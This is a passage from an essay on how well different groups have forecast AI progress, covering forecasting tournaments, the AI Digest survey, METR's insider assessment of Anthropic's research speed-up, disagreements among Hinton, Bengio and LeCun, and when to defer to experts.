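Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four results. The results aren't independent evidence, because nearly all the forecasters failed to anticipate how quickly language models were about to improve. Treated as one surprise, the outcomes were between two and four times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. Multiplying the probabilities in each column, as if the results were independent, would raise that to about 65 times. This is real evidence in the experts' favour, but one event can't establish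 that a group has a lasting advantage.

It isn't clear how many of these experts were AI specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes them as experts in various domains relevant to existential risk, which included nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as well as AI. The institute compared accuracy using experts who answered questions within their own field, but its summary of the AI results refers only to "domain experts" and doesn't say how many had built or studied neural networks. Someone could qualify as an expert on AI risk through work on policy. The tournament therefore shows that people in the expert group did better on AI, but not that knowledge of deep learning helped.

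The experts expected more technical progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50, while the superforecasters' was $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million and an actual total of 0.01 million. The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters about AI, which progressed quickly, but less accurate about climate technology, which progressed slowly. A general habit of expecting technology to advance would produce both results without any technical knowledge.

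Individual forecasters of either kind also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. On these questions, combining many forecasts helped much more than picking the right kind of forecaster. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups, but the median still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

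The tournament provides little evidence about which group is right in the long run, because short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The two groups do disagree about one AGI question that will resolve soon. The experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%.

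### The AI Digest forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI analysed the results and describes the respondents as fairly junior and committed. Of the respondents, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

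| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning engineering (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
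| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These are good forecasts of the benchmarks, at least for one year ahead. Some respondents also gave ranges they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Between 70% and 87% of those ranges did for the benchmarks, which is close to well calibrated, but only 58% did for revenue. The respondents knew AI well and were very optimistic about it, but as a group they underestimated how fast business spending on it would grow. They tended to assume that revenue would double or triple, and it grew nearly fivefold. The survey had also given them an out-of-date starting figure, but even tripling the correct one would have led to only about $19 billion.

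The FrontierMath forecasts were almost exactly right when combined, but this is less impressive than it looks, because errors in opposite directions offset each other. During the forecasting period, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards.

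An analyst at Epoch AI, which made this benchmark, forecast models' scores on it less accurately than the crowd did. He knew that about a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level, and he expected models to score above 50% easily in 2025. He considered even 75% reasonable because he thought models would soon solve most of the graduate-level problems. But the levels didn't match how hard the problems were for models, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

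Some respondents also misjudged OSWorld because of technical arguments. Those with low forecasts tended to think that using a computer requires a model to understand images, which language models were bad at, but much of the test turned out not to need a graphical interface. Inferring from a proof about transformers that they can't track a chain of swaps is the same mistake. Forecasters need to check whether a task depends on a weakness before they can predict much from it. Some people forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the highest that the tasks allow, which they could have avoided by reading the description.

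The survey recorded both respondents' AI experience and their accuracy, so it comes close to testing the question directly. Based on the published percentages, around 60 respondents had more than five years of experience and about 110 had none. But Epoch AI compared scores only by respondents' timelines, not by their experience. People who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmarks than those who expected it sooner (an average of +0.059 against −0.014, on a scale where individuals ranged from about −6 to 2). A gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

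Several of the named high scorers forecast AI for a living. Ajeya Cotra came third out of 413, five years after publishing the biological anchors report, which had underestimated algorithmic progress. Peter Wildeford, who regularly ranks near the top of forecasting contests, came 14th, and three AI Futures Project staff members came 10th, 16th and 41st. They had worked hard on exactly these questions, so their results don't separate the effect of understanding neural networks from the effect of practice at forecasting AI.

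### Computer scientists, economists and superforecasters

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the largest continuing effort to compare groups of forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the panel's members every month. The panel initially included 76 computer scientists (more than half of them professors), 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

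In the first three surveys, the computer scientists' forecasts hardly differed from the economists', though we would expect them to differ if knowing how networks work changed people's forecasts. The researchers compared every pair of expert groups on every question about the speed of progress and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would give about 20. With around 70 people in a group, such a test usually misses differences smaller than about half a standard deviation, so it could have missed a modest effect. But the surveys show no sign of the large gap that people expect between sceptical economists and excited engineers.

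Individuals within these groups disagreed far more. A quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. The superforecasters were usually close to the experts, but when the two groups differed, the superforecasters expected less progress about six times out of seven.

Several questions have now resolved or nearly resolved, and in most of them AI progressed faster than the experts expected. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on a set of hard programming problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.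 The error is less dramatic than it sounds, because the test had only 15 problems and, as a commenter pointed out, earlier models had together already solved three of them.

In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast METR's stricter time horizon, the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time. The best system's horizon was then an hour and a half. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. All three groups had expected about as much progress in eight months as had appeared in under three weeks, and expertise had made little difference to the forecasts.

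The superforecasters were no longer the most cautious group on this question. They expected eight-hour tasks in 2028, the experts in 2030 and the public in 2037. They had also changed their minds more about AI's likely effect on society by 2040, which panel members rated on a ten-point scale that runs up to the rise of humanity. In nine months, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, closing about half the gap. If the experts knew something in 2025 that the superforecasters didn't, the superforecasters seem to have learned much of it by watching what happened.

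### Choosing between two research ideas

In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested a kind of prediction much closer to a machine learning researcher's daily work than most of these questions are. They took pairs of ideas from recent papers, such as two methods for getting round a model's safety training, and asked which one had scored better on a set of benchmarks. If technical knowledge helps people predict anything about AI, it ought to help them predict these results.

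Wen and colleagues recruited 25 specialists to compare pairs of ideas from language processing. The specialists picked the better idea 48.9% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Wen and colleagues also trained a language model on about 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up related papers. It scored 64.4% on the same questions and 77% on the full test of 1,585 pairs, which covered more areas. Leading models without this training did no better than guessing.

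The percentages fit a test of 45 pairs of ideas, with the specialists right on 22 and the model right on 29. If there were 45 pairs, the specialists' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 63%, so they may have had some skill that the test was too small to detect. The pairs were also hard because every idea had seemed promising enough for somebody to test, and the hopeless ones never reached a journal or conference.

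The trained model's success matters more than the specialists' exact score because it means the descriptions contained clues to the result. Kahneman and Klein's conditions may explain why the specialists missed them. The model was trained on thousands of pairs labeled with the answer, while a researcher might run a few dozen serious comparisons in a career and learns about many others from papers that leave out what failed.

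A timelines forecaster doesn't need to be able to pick the better of two research ideas. If ten laboratories test a hundred ideas each, the forecaster has to estimate how much the best few will add, and the past rate of algorithmic progress is a decent guide to that. But the result weakens one argument for deferring to specialists, which is that they can see further ahead because they have a feel for which approaches will work. If they can't tell which of two finished ideas did better, they are unlikely to know which of the ideas still being developed will matter in 2032.

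### Who has been closest since early 2025

Todd compared a wider range of forecasters over the 18 months to October 2026. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. He found that the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and estimates that what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

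Superforecasters and *AI 2027* both underestimated AI companies' revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, which many readers considered far too aggressive, projected only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion. Most other developments have been slower than that scenario, at 70% to 90% of its pace.

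Todd also scores his own forecasts. His mistakes are instructive because he writes about AI and doesn't design it. In 2025, his median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 was 32%, higher than most of the panel's. Models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. He did well on time horizons, forecasting six hours when most people expected three. His revenue forecast of $225 billion may turn out to be too high.

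One of the two main reasons he gives for his errors is that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the previous year's faster trend would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. Someone who trained reasoning models might have judged this better, but the disagreement over METR's trend showed that knowing the cause of a change isn't always enough to predict how long it will last.

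His other mistake was in arithmetic. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, on which steady progress multiplies the odds of a right answer by a roughly constant factor. Going from 2% to 4% doubles the odds, so the same progress would raise a score of 10% to about 18%, not 12%. People who add percentage points will therefore forecast too little progress at the bottom of the curve. Correcting this mistake required no knowledge of architectures. Todd says he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

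Todd's ranking is informal. He chose the questions, they cover one period of unusually fast progress, and he had already argued in *The case for AGI by 2030* that progress would be fast. In such a period, groups that expect more progress look more accurate, whatever their reasons. A ranking for 1960 to 1980 would have put Herbert Simon, who expected rapid progress, near the bottom, and people who knew nothing about computers and expected little from them near the top.

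Most people, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd finds that they were right. Experts have therefore been less accurate about AI's capabilities than about its economic effects, where predicting no change was a safe guess.

### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario

The most admired single forecast came from outside machine learning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had been a graduate student in philosophy before he worked on AI forecasting, published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. In this year-by-year story of how AI might develop, he correctly predicted models that reason through a problem in written steps, systems that spend more computation to get better answers, training runs costing over $100 million and tight American controls on chip exports.

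He got some of his predictions wrong. He expected AI to match human experts in 2025 at Diplomacy, a negotiation game that combines language with strategy, but Meta's Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in November 2022. His forecast was about three years too late, even though he had a reputation for expecting rapid progress.

The scenario is good evidence that a forecaster doesn't need a degree in the subject or a job building models. But Kokotajlo had read the research on scaling closely and used it throughout the scenario, so it doesn't show that ignorance is harmless. He would probably have passed the explaining questions in the table of familiarity, though it's unclear whether he would have passed the implementing ones.

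He took a job at OpenAI in 2022 and has said that his timelines then got shorter. He attributed this mostly to building models of the question again, and less to anything he learned at the company. His account is suggestive at best, because people are not always good at knowing what changed their minds.

As with Legg's date, people remember the scenario because it came true, so luck may explain part of its accuracy. But few people wrote anything so detailed, and the scenario contained many separate claims, which makes pure luck less likely. A forecaster's later predictions are a better test, because they weren't selected for having come true. In the AI Digest survey, Kokotajlo came 41st out of 413, and eighth among the 138 people who answered before o3. That puts him in the top tenth, though other forecasters did better. He did worst on RE-Bench, where he expected more progress than there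 was.

### Knowledge, interest and optimism

Every comparison so far groups people by labels such as "AI researcher", "computer scientist" or "superforecaster", which don't measure what a person knows. A computer scientist on the expert panel may work on databases, and a superforecaster may train language models in their spare time. If many people are in the wrong group, the groups will look more alike and the comparisons will understate any advantage from technical knowledge.

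The opposite error is also possible, because people who choose to work on AI tend to be those who expected it to matter. Suppose knowledge makes no difference, and everyone is either an enthusiast, who gives rapid progress a 40% chance, or a sceptic, who gives it 2%. If 60% of the experts and 20% of the superforecasters are enthusiasts, the experts will average 24.8% and the superforecasters 9.6%, which are almost exactly the tournament's figures for AI.

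The AI Digest results are some evidence against this explanation, since respondents who expected HLMI sooner forecast that year's benchmark results no more accurately than those who expected it later. But nearly everyone in that survey was an enthusiast by ordinary standards, so it provides little evidence about how enthusiasts compare with sceptics.

Statistically adjusting for optimism can't fully solve the problem, because optimism may be partly a result of knowledge. Gwern expected large networks to succeed because he had read the experiments. Comparing only forecasters who were equally optimistic in 2020 would leave out the main benefit he got from that reading. Researchers would ideally know what forecasters believed before they learned any deep learning, but nobody recorded that.

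No published study appears to have tested people's knowledge of deep learning and then scored the same people's forecasts about AI. The organisers of a survey like AI Digest's could do this without much difficulty by adding a quiz on explaining and implementing deep learning, asking about experience and earlier forecasts, and publishing the forecasting scores by quiz result. If the correlation between knowledge and accuracy were 0.2, around 200 people would usually be enough to detect it. The questions would have to cover several years, because a burst of progress in a single year could make the optimists look skilled again.

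An experiment would be better still. In the IARPA tournament, the organisers gave some randomly chosen forecasters about an hour of training in probability, and their accuracy improved by roughly 10%. A similar experiment could randomly assign forecasters to either a short course on gradient descent, transformers and scaling laws or a course of equal length on base rates and trend lines. Because the assignment would be random, neither interest in AI nor earlier optimism could explain a difference in the results.

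## Relying on specialists and laboratory insiders

A forecaster who lacks technical knowledge can rely on specialists, as people do with doctors and mechanics. AI forecasters have an extra reason to do this, because some of the best evidence about AI progress is inside a few companies. But the specialists disagree, and the companies publish only part of what they know. Someone who can't assess an argument about neural networks may also struggle to assess the people making it.

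### What insiders know

Staff at the leading companies use new models months before anyone else. They know which experiments failed, while outsiders mostly hear about the ones that worked. If a company has tried ten ways to make a model keep learning after training and none has worked, an outsider can't tell whether anyone has tried. Insiders can also measure how fast their own research is going.

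METR, which produced the time-horizon measurements, got an unusually close look at this kind of evidence in 2026. For 11 weeks between August and October, its researchers studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and staff surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees. They published their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

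METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and thought most of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

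Those differences matter a great deal to a forecaster. If advanced AI is eight years away at the old pace, it is a little over six years away at a steady 1.3 times that pace, four years at double, and under three years at triple.

The unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. The blogger thezvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there had been a single jump and otherwise no change of pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The unreleased models made that hard to argue. Three of the unreleased models had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

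### Evidence that outsiders can't check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress down. METR could say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

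Outsiders therefore have METR's conclusion and its stated uncertainty, but they can't follow much of the reasoning that connects the evidence to them. thezvi thinks METR is implying that the hidden case is stronger than the published one. That may be right, but METR also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as more detailed data arrived, so it wasn't confident in its finding that none would bind within a year.

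People easily imagine that a secret hides more than it does. By one account, Soviet planners saw that the American Space Shuttle would never save the money its supporters promised. They inferred that it must have a secret use, and built a copy so they would be ready when they found out what that use was.

Some inside evidence is also weaker than it sounds. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Yet METR estimated that the pace of progress had only doubled. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that such results were of little use for judging the overall level of risk, because of the small sample, the framing of the questions and people's difficulty in giving calibrated answers. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers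 believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. So although insiders know things that outsiders don't, they may not know how much AI is helping them.

Companies can also summarise their evidence in ways that change its meaning. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might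 already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's access has since grown. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, though model architecture remains off limits. The evaluators will have to judge the pace of progress mainly from scores, internal data and interviews, without the details a deep learning specialist might most want to see.

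### How long the advantage lasts

Insiders usually learn of a model's abilities months before the public does. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In September 2024 the company introduced its first reasoning model, o1, without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method that gave similar results. Failed experiments can stay private much longer, because companies have little reason to publish them and may benefit if competitors waste money repeating them.

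Seeing today's best model six months early helps a lot in forecasting next year's benchmark scores, but much less in forecasting whether AGI will arrive in 2032 or 2045, because it only shows where the field will be in half a year. For the longer forecast, it is more useful to know that the rate of progress has changed. In the eight-year example, a doubled pace moves the date by four years, compared with half a year for a six-month head start.

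But companies had already disclosed some of this. Six weeks before METR's assessment, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5. thezvi argues that anyone who revised their forecast sharply in November should have done so earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was accelerating their research. Several well-informed people evidently hadn't believed them. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Their doubts were reasonable, because AI companies benefit when people think AI is improving quickly. METR's assessment mostly added a reason to believe the companies.

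### A novice and two experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) describes the general problem of a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has no opinion on the subject that the novice trusts enough to choose between them. He compares the novice to a juror who hears conflicting eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman asks whether a novice has similar ways to check someone whose expertise is intellectual.

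He suggests five sources of evidence:

1. The arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other.
2. Whether other experts agree.
3. What people who can assess expertise think of them, including through credentials.
4. Their interests and biases.
5. Their track records.

The fifth works because some specialist claims become easy to check later. A novice can't follow an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse but can see whether the sky darkens on the right day.

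Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that these are the right things to look for but doubts that novices can use them reliably when they most need to. A well-prepared lobbyist may out-argue a real scientist. Agreement among experts counts only if they reached it independently enough, and judging that takes expertise in the field. Levy thinks people mostly use the criteria to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, so the criteria give little help to someone who started out trusting the wrong people.

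### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun are a good test of Goldman's criteria. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton helped to popularise backpropagation and co-wrote the AlexNet paper, Bengio's group introduced attention for machine translation, and LeCun built early convolutional networks that read handwritten cheques. A gap in basic technical knowledge therefore can't explain their disagreements.

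The table gives dated public statements by the three, by Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, and by Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind.

| Person | Date of statement | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | August 2025 | AGI in 5 to 20 years is a reasonable bet |
| Bengio | 2023 | Superhuman AI in 5 to 20 years |
| LeCun | October 2024 | Years, if not a decade, to get his proposed design for human-level AI working |
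| Sutskever | November 2025 | AI that learns as well as a person, and then surpasses people, in 5 to 20 years |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | About a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade |

All of these statements predate METR's assessment. The forecast dates are surprisingly close, given how sharply some of these people disagree in public. Ten years from LeCun's statement is 2034, which is within Hinton's range of 2030 to 2045.

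These researchers disagree more about how AI will reach human level. LeCun thinks language models will not lead to human-level AI and wants systems that learn a model of the physical world. Hinton is far more impressed by language models and thinks they understand what they say. Sutskever said in 2025 that another hundredfold increase in scale would not transform what AI can do, and that the field needed new research. Hassabis has said that AI still needs continual learning, models of the world, and better reasoning and planning. Sutskever and Hassabis still give fairly early dates because they expect somebody to make the necessary discoveries soon.

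Specialists disagree most sharply about danger. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could cause human extinction, and LeCun rejects this. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that Hinton recently called a 10% chance of catastrophe "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

**Arguments.** A novice can follow some of the technical arguments with a little help. In 2023 LeCun argued that language models are bound to go wrong in long answers. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, then an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

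(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.001 and n = 5,000, the formula gives a 0.7% chance of a correct answer. The arithmetic is right, and a novice can check it. But the argument is weak because it assumes that the model can't recover from a mistake. Reasoning models often notice and correct their mistakes, and they now produce correct answers after many thousands of tokens of work. To see the problem, a listener needs to know roughly how a model generates text, which is much less than LeCun knows. The argument is a poor reason to doubt language models, but its failure doesn't show that Hinton is right about them.

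In a survey reported by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, 76% of researchers agreed with LeCun that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Researchers are badly split on how dangerous AI is. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, cites a December 2024 survey in which the middle half of estimates for the probability of extinction or a similar disaster ran from 1% to 25%. He observes that an outsider can usually trust a consensus, but that there isn't one on this question.

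The five aren't independent either. LeCun worked in Hinton's group after his doctorate, Bengio worked with LeCun at Bell Labs, and Sutskever was Hinton's student. Any view they all hold may partly come from shared training. Their disagreement is therefore more informative, since it has persisted despite decades of contact.

Prizes don't distinguish the three, although Hinton has also won a Nobel Prize. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* argues that their views deserve some weight because they are deep learning experts, and a little more because they persisted with neural networks when few others did. But the people building the newest models know more about their details, so credentials from 2012 are a poor guide to who knows what models can do in 2026.

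Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Sutskever each hold views that could be convenient for them, though Hinton has the least obvious financial stake. He left Google in 2023, citing his age but also warning about the technology. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop safer AI, and it can raise money more easily if people think the danger is serious. LeCun left Meta and started a company to build the alternative to language models that he recommends. Sutskever's emphasis on research over scale suits his company, which has less computing power than the largest AI companies. But people often start organisations because of what they believe, and LeCun was criticising language models long before he had a company that depended on the criticism.

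All three were right to bet on neural networks. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* points out that they did so partly because networks resemble the brain, which may not be why networks work, so their success is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks. Their more specific forecasts are mixed. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years, but hospitals still employ them. He also put general AI too far in the future, once thinking it was 30 to 50 years away. LeCun wrongly predicted that models trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed. Like almost everyone else, the three did not foresee how quickly language models would improve.

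A novice who works through the five criteria won't find a clear winner. Working knowledge of deep learning isn't enough to settle the dispute, because some of the people who know the most about it disagree. They disagree about how many important ideas are missing, how quickly people will find them and whether people will be able to control the result, and knowing how backpropagation works doesn't answer those questions.

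This doesn't make their knowledge worthless. People quote these three together because the three disagree, which makes specialists in general look more divided than they are. All five people in the table also expect something like human-level AI to be possible within a couple of decades, so technical knowledge may have narrowed the range of views without producing agreement.

Track records are the most promising of Goldman's criteria when applied to AI, because benchmarks and product releases give forecasters many chances to be right or wrong in public. It is still hard to decide how much weight a record should carry, because one can list a person's past mistakes without knowing whether to discount their next forecast by 10% or 90%. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* examines how much people should defer to Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimates of risk. Its writer later said that a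 second version should either drop the overall claim about how much to defer or defend it more explicitly.

### Incentives to say soon, and to say late

Jessica Taylor, a researcher who had worked on AI alignment, made the best-known argument that self-interest biases forecasts. She argued in 2019 that people asking for money do better by promising results soon. The founder of the Human Brain Project, for example, predicted in 2009 that a simulated human brain was ten years away. The European Union backed the project heavily, and within a few years many observers thought it had failed. Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s promised advanced AI from parallel computing and cost the government hundreds of millions of dollars. Fear of a rival can also encourage short timelines, since each side can justify its spending by claiming that the other is close.

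Taylor also thought that the field treated critics badly. According to Taylor, AI researchers shunned Hubert Dreyfus in the 1960s, and later complained about the style of deep learning critics such as Gary Marcus instead of answering their points. One researcher Taylor quoted replied that the quotation lacked context, and that he was more sceptical than Marcus about near-term AGI.

Paul Christiano replied that people criticised short timelines about as much as long ones. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, argued that long timelines were the respectable view, because many researchers associated short ones with hype and those who had lived through earlier collapses in AI funding feared another. She named Hinton, Bengio and LeCun among the prominent researchers who had said that AGI was far away.

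Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, suggested that researchers could also find distant dates for AGI comfortable. If they say that AGI is very far off but that narrow AI will be hugely useful, they get most of the benefit of working on something important without having to think about the worst consequences.

Both kinds of pressure are plausible, but neither side measured their strength. Scott Alexander complained that Taylor could have written an equally convincing essay about bias towards long timelines. He also pointed out that many people he knew who expected AGI soon worked for non-profits. Another commenter answered that non-profits and academics have an incentive too, because a dangerous new technology makes their advice more valuable.

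Examining people's incentives also can't replace the technical argument. In an accompanying document, Taylor was 99% sure that the number of lifetimes of experience needed to train human-level AI would be over 10,000 times the number of games the Go program AlphaZero had needed. One critic put the probability at about 50% and saw little support for Taylor's figure. This difference accounted for most of their disagreement about the date, and no one could tell from their motives which estimate was better.

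The people whom Taylor suspected look better in light of later events. One commenter who had worried about hype in 2019 wrote six years later that they had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical importance, and that its boosters had been right about the direction. Todd's scores fit a mild version of Taylor's argument, since company leaders were a little too optimistic, but the groups with less to gain from early dates were too pessimistic by a larger margin.

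The two versions of Anthropic's risk report show how hard it is to predict how incentives will bias a company's claims. A company preparing to sell shares might want investors to think its research is accelerating. But Anthropic was also telling the public that its models were safe enough, and the public version of the report described the speed-up more cautiously than the private one.

Evaluators have interests too. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. CNA reports that experts are concerned that companies choose their own evaluators. METR might be gentler with a company that could withdraw its access. In this case, however, it published a finding that Anthropic's public statement had understated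 the acceleration, which is some evidence that it can disagree with a company that gives it access.

### Deferring to others or forming a view

Forecasters still have to decide what to do with this conflicting testimony. The March 2026 LessWrong post *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* described the temptation to give up. Its author reasoned that a newcomer is unlikely to improve on the forecasts of people such as Kokotajlo and Cotra, who are clever, have better information and have spent thousands more hours on the subject. The author half-seriously considered assigning a forecaster to each face of a die and planning a career around the roll.

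Someone with no opinions about AI timelines and no knowledge of deep learning can do better than picking a forecaster at random by averaging the forecasts, which protects against choosing the worst one. Suppose that three forecasters put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 10%, 50% and 90%. On the Brier score from the IARPA tournament, where lower is better, their average of 50% will score 0.50 whether or not AGI arrives by then. Picking one of the three at random will score 0.71 on average in either case.

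Choosing whose forecasts to average is a harder problem. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* argues that there is no neutral way to defer. Deferring to superforecasters prioritizes calibration, while deferring to company leaders prioritizes inside information. A typical machine learning professor may have thought about timelines for only 20 minutes. Anyone choosing among these groups must decide which kind of knowledge matters, and so needs a view on much of what they hoped to avoid thinking about.

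The post also rejects the opposite extreme of forming a fully independent view, which would mean learning machine learning from scratch, ignoring every existing forecast and building a new model of computing growth. Almost nobody does this. The author recommends "mindful deferring", which means studying the arguments well enough to understand why the experts believe what they do. Someone who has done this can judge whether a new result should change a date, while someone who has only copied the date has to wait for the original forecaster to react. For example, a person who knows that Hassabis's date depends partly on continual learning can revise it as soon as somebody solves that problem.

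This is a strong argument for learning the basics, although it bears more on a forecast's usefulness than on its accuracy. The copied date may still be more accurate. Levy would also warn that a little knowledge can make novices overconfident, so that someone who has learned what attention is may start to overrule specialists. It is safer to use the knowledge to ask specialists better questions. Someone who talks with them regularly can acquire the interactional expertise that let Collins question Barish, without pretending to be able to do their work.

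One participant in an online discussion similarly suggested that people who defer to superforecasters talk with one, or read the explanations that some have published, and check whether the reasoning fits the technical facts. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, from two computer scientists' newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that people who estimate the risk of human extinction from AI need to justify their estimates, because a probability has no authority by itself. It adds that nobody would accept an 80% chance of an alien landing without asking for the evidence. The article doesn't extend this complaint to forecasting in general, but asking for reasons is sensible there too.

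Many people combine their own reasoning with some deference to others. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He bases the earlier dates mainly on trends such as METR's time horizons. Part of the probability after 2045 reflects the views of some intelligent people who expect much slower progress, even though their arguments haven't persuaded him.

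### Counting the same opinion twice

Deferring to experts can mislead other people if they count borrowed opinions as new evidence. Suppose a well-informed person is three times as likely to predict AGI before 2035 if it will arrive by then as if it won't. Someone who starts with even odds and hears one such prediction should move to 75%. Four independent predictions would multiply the odds by 3⁴ = 81, which gives nearly 99%. But if three of the four people copied the first, they would have made the same prediction whether or not it was true, so they add no evidence and the probability should stay at 75%.

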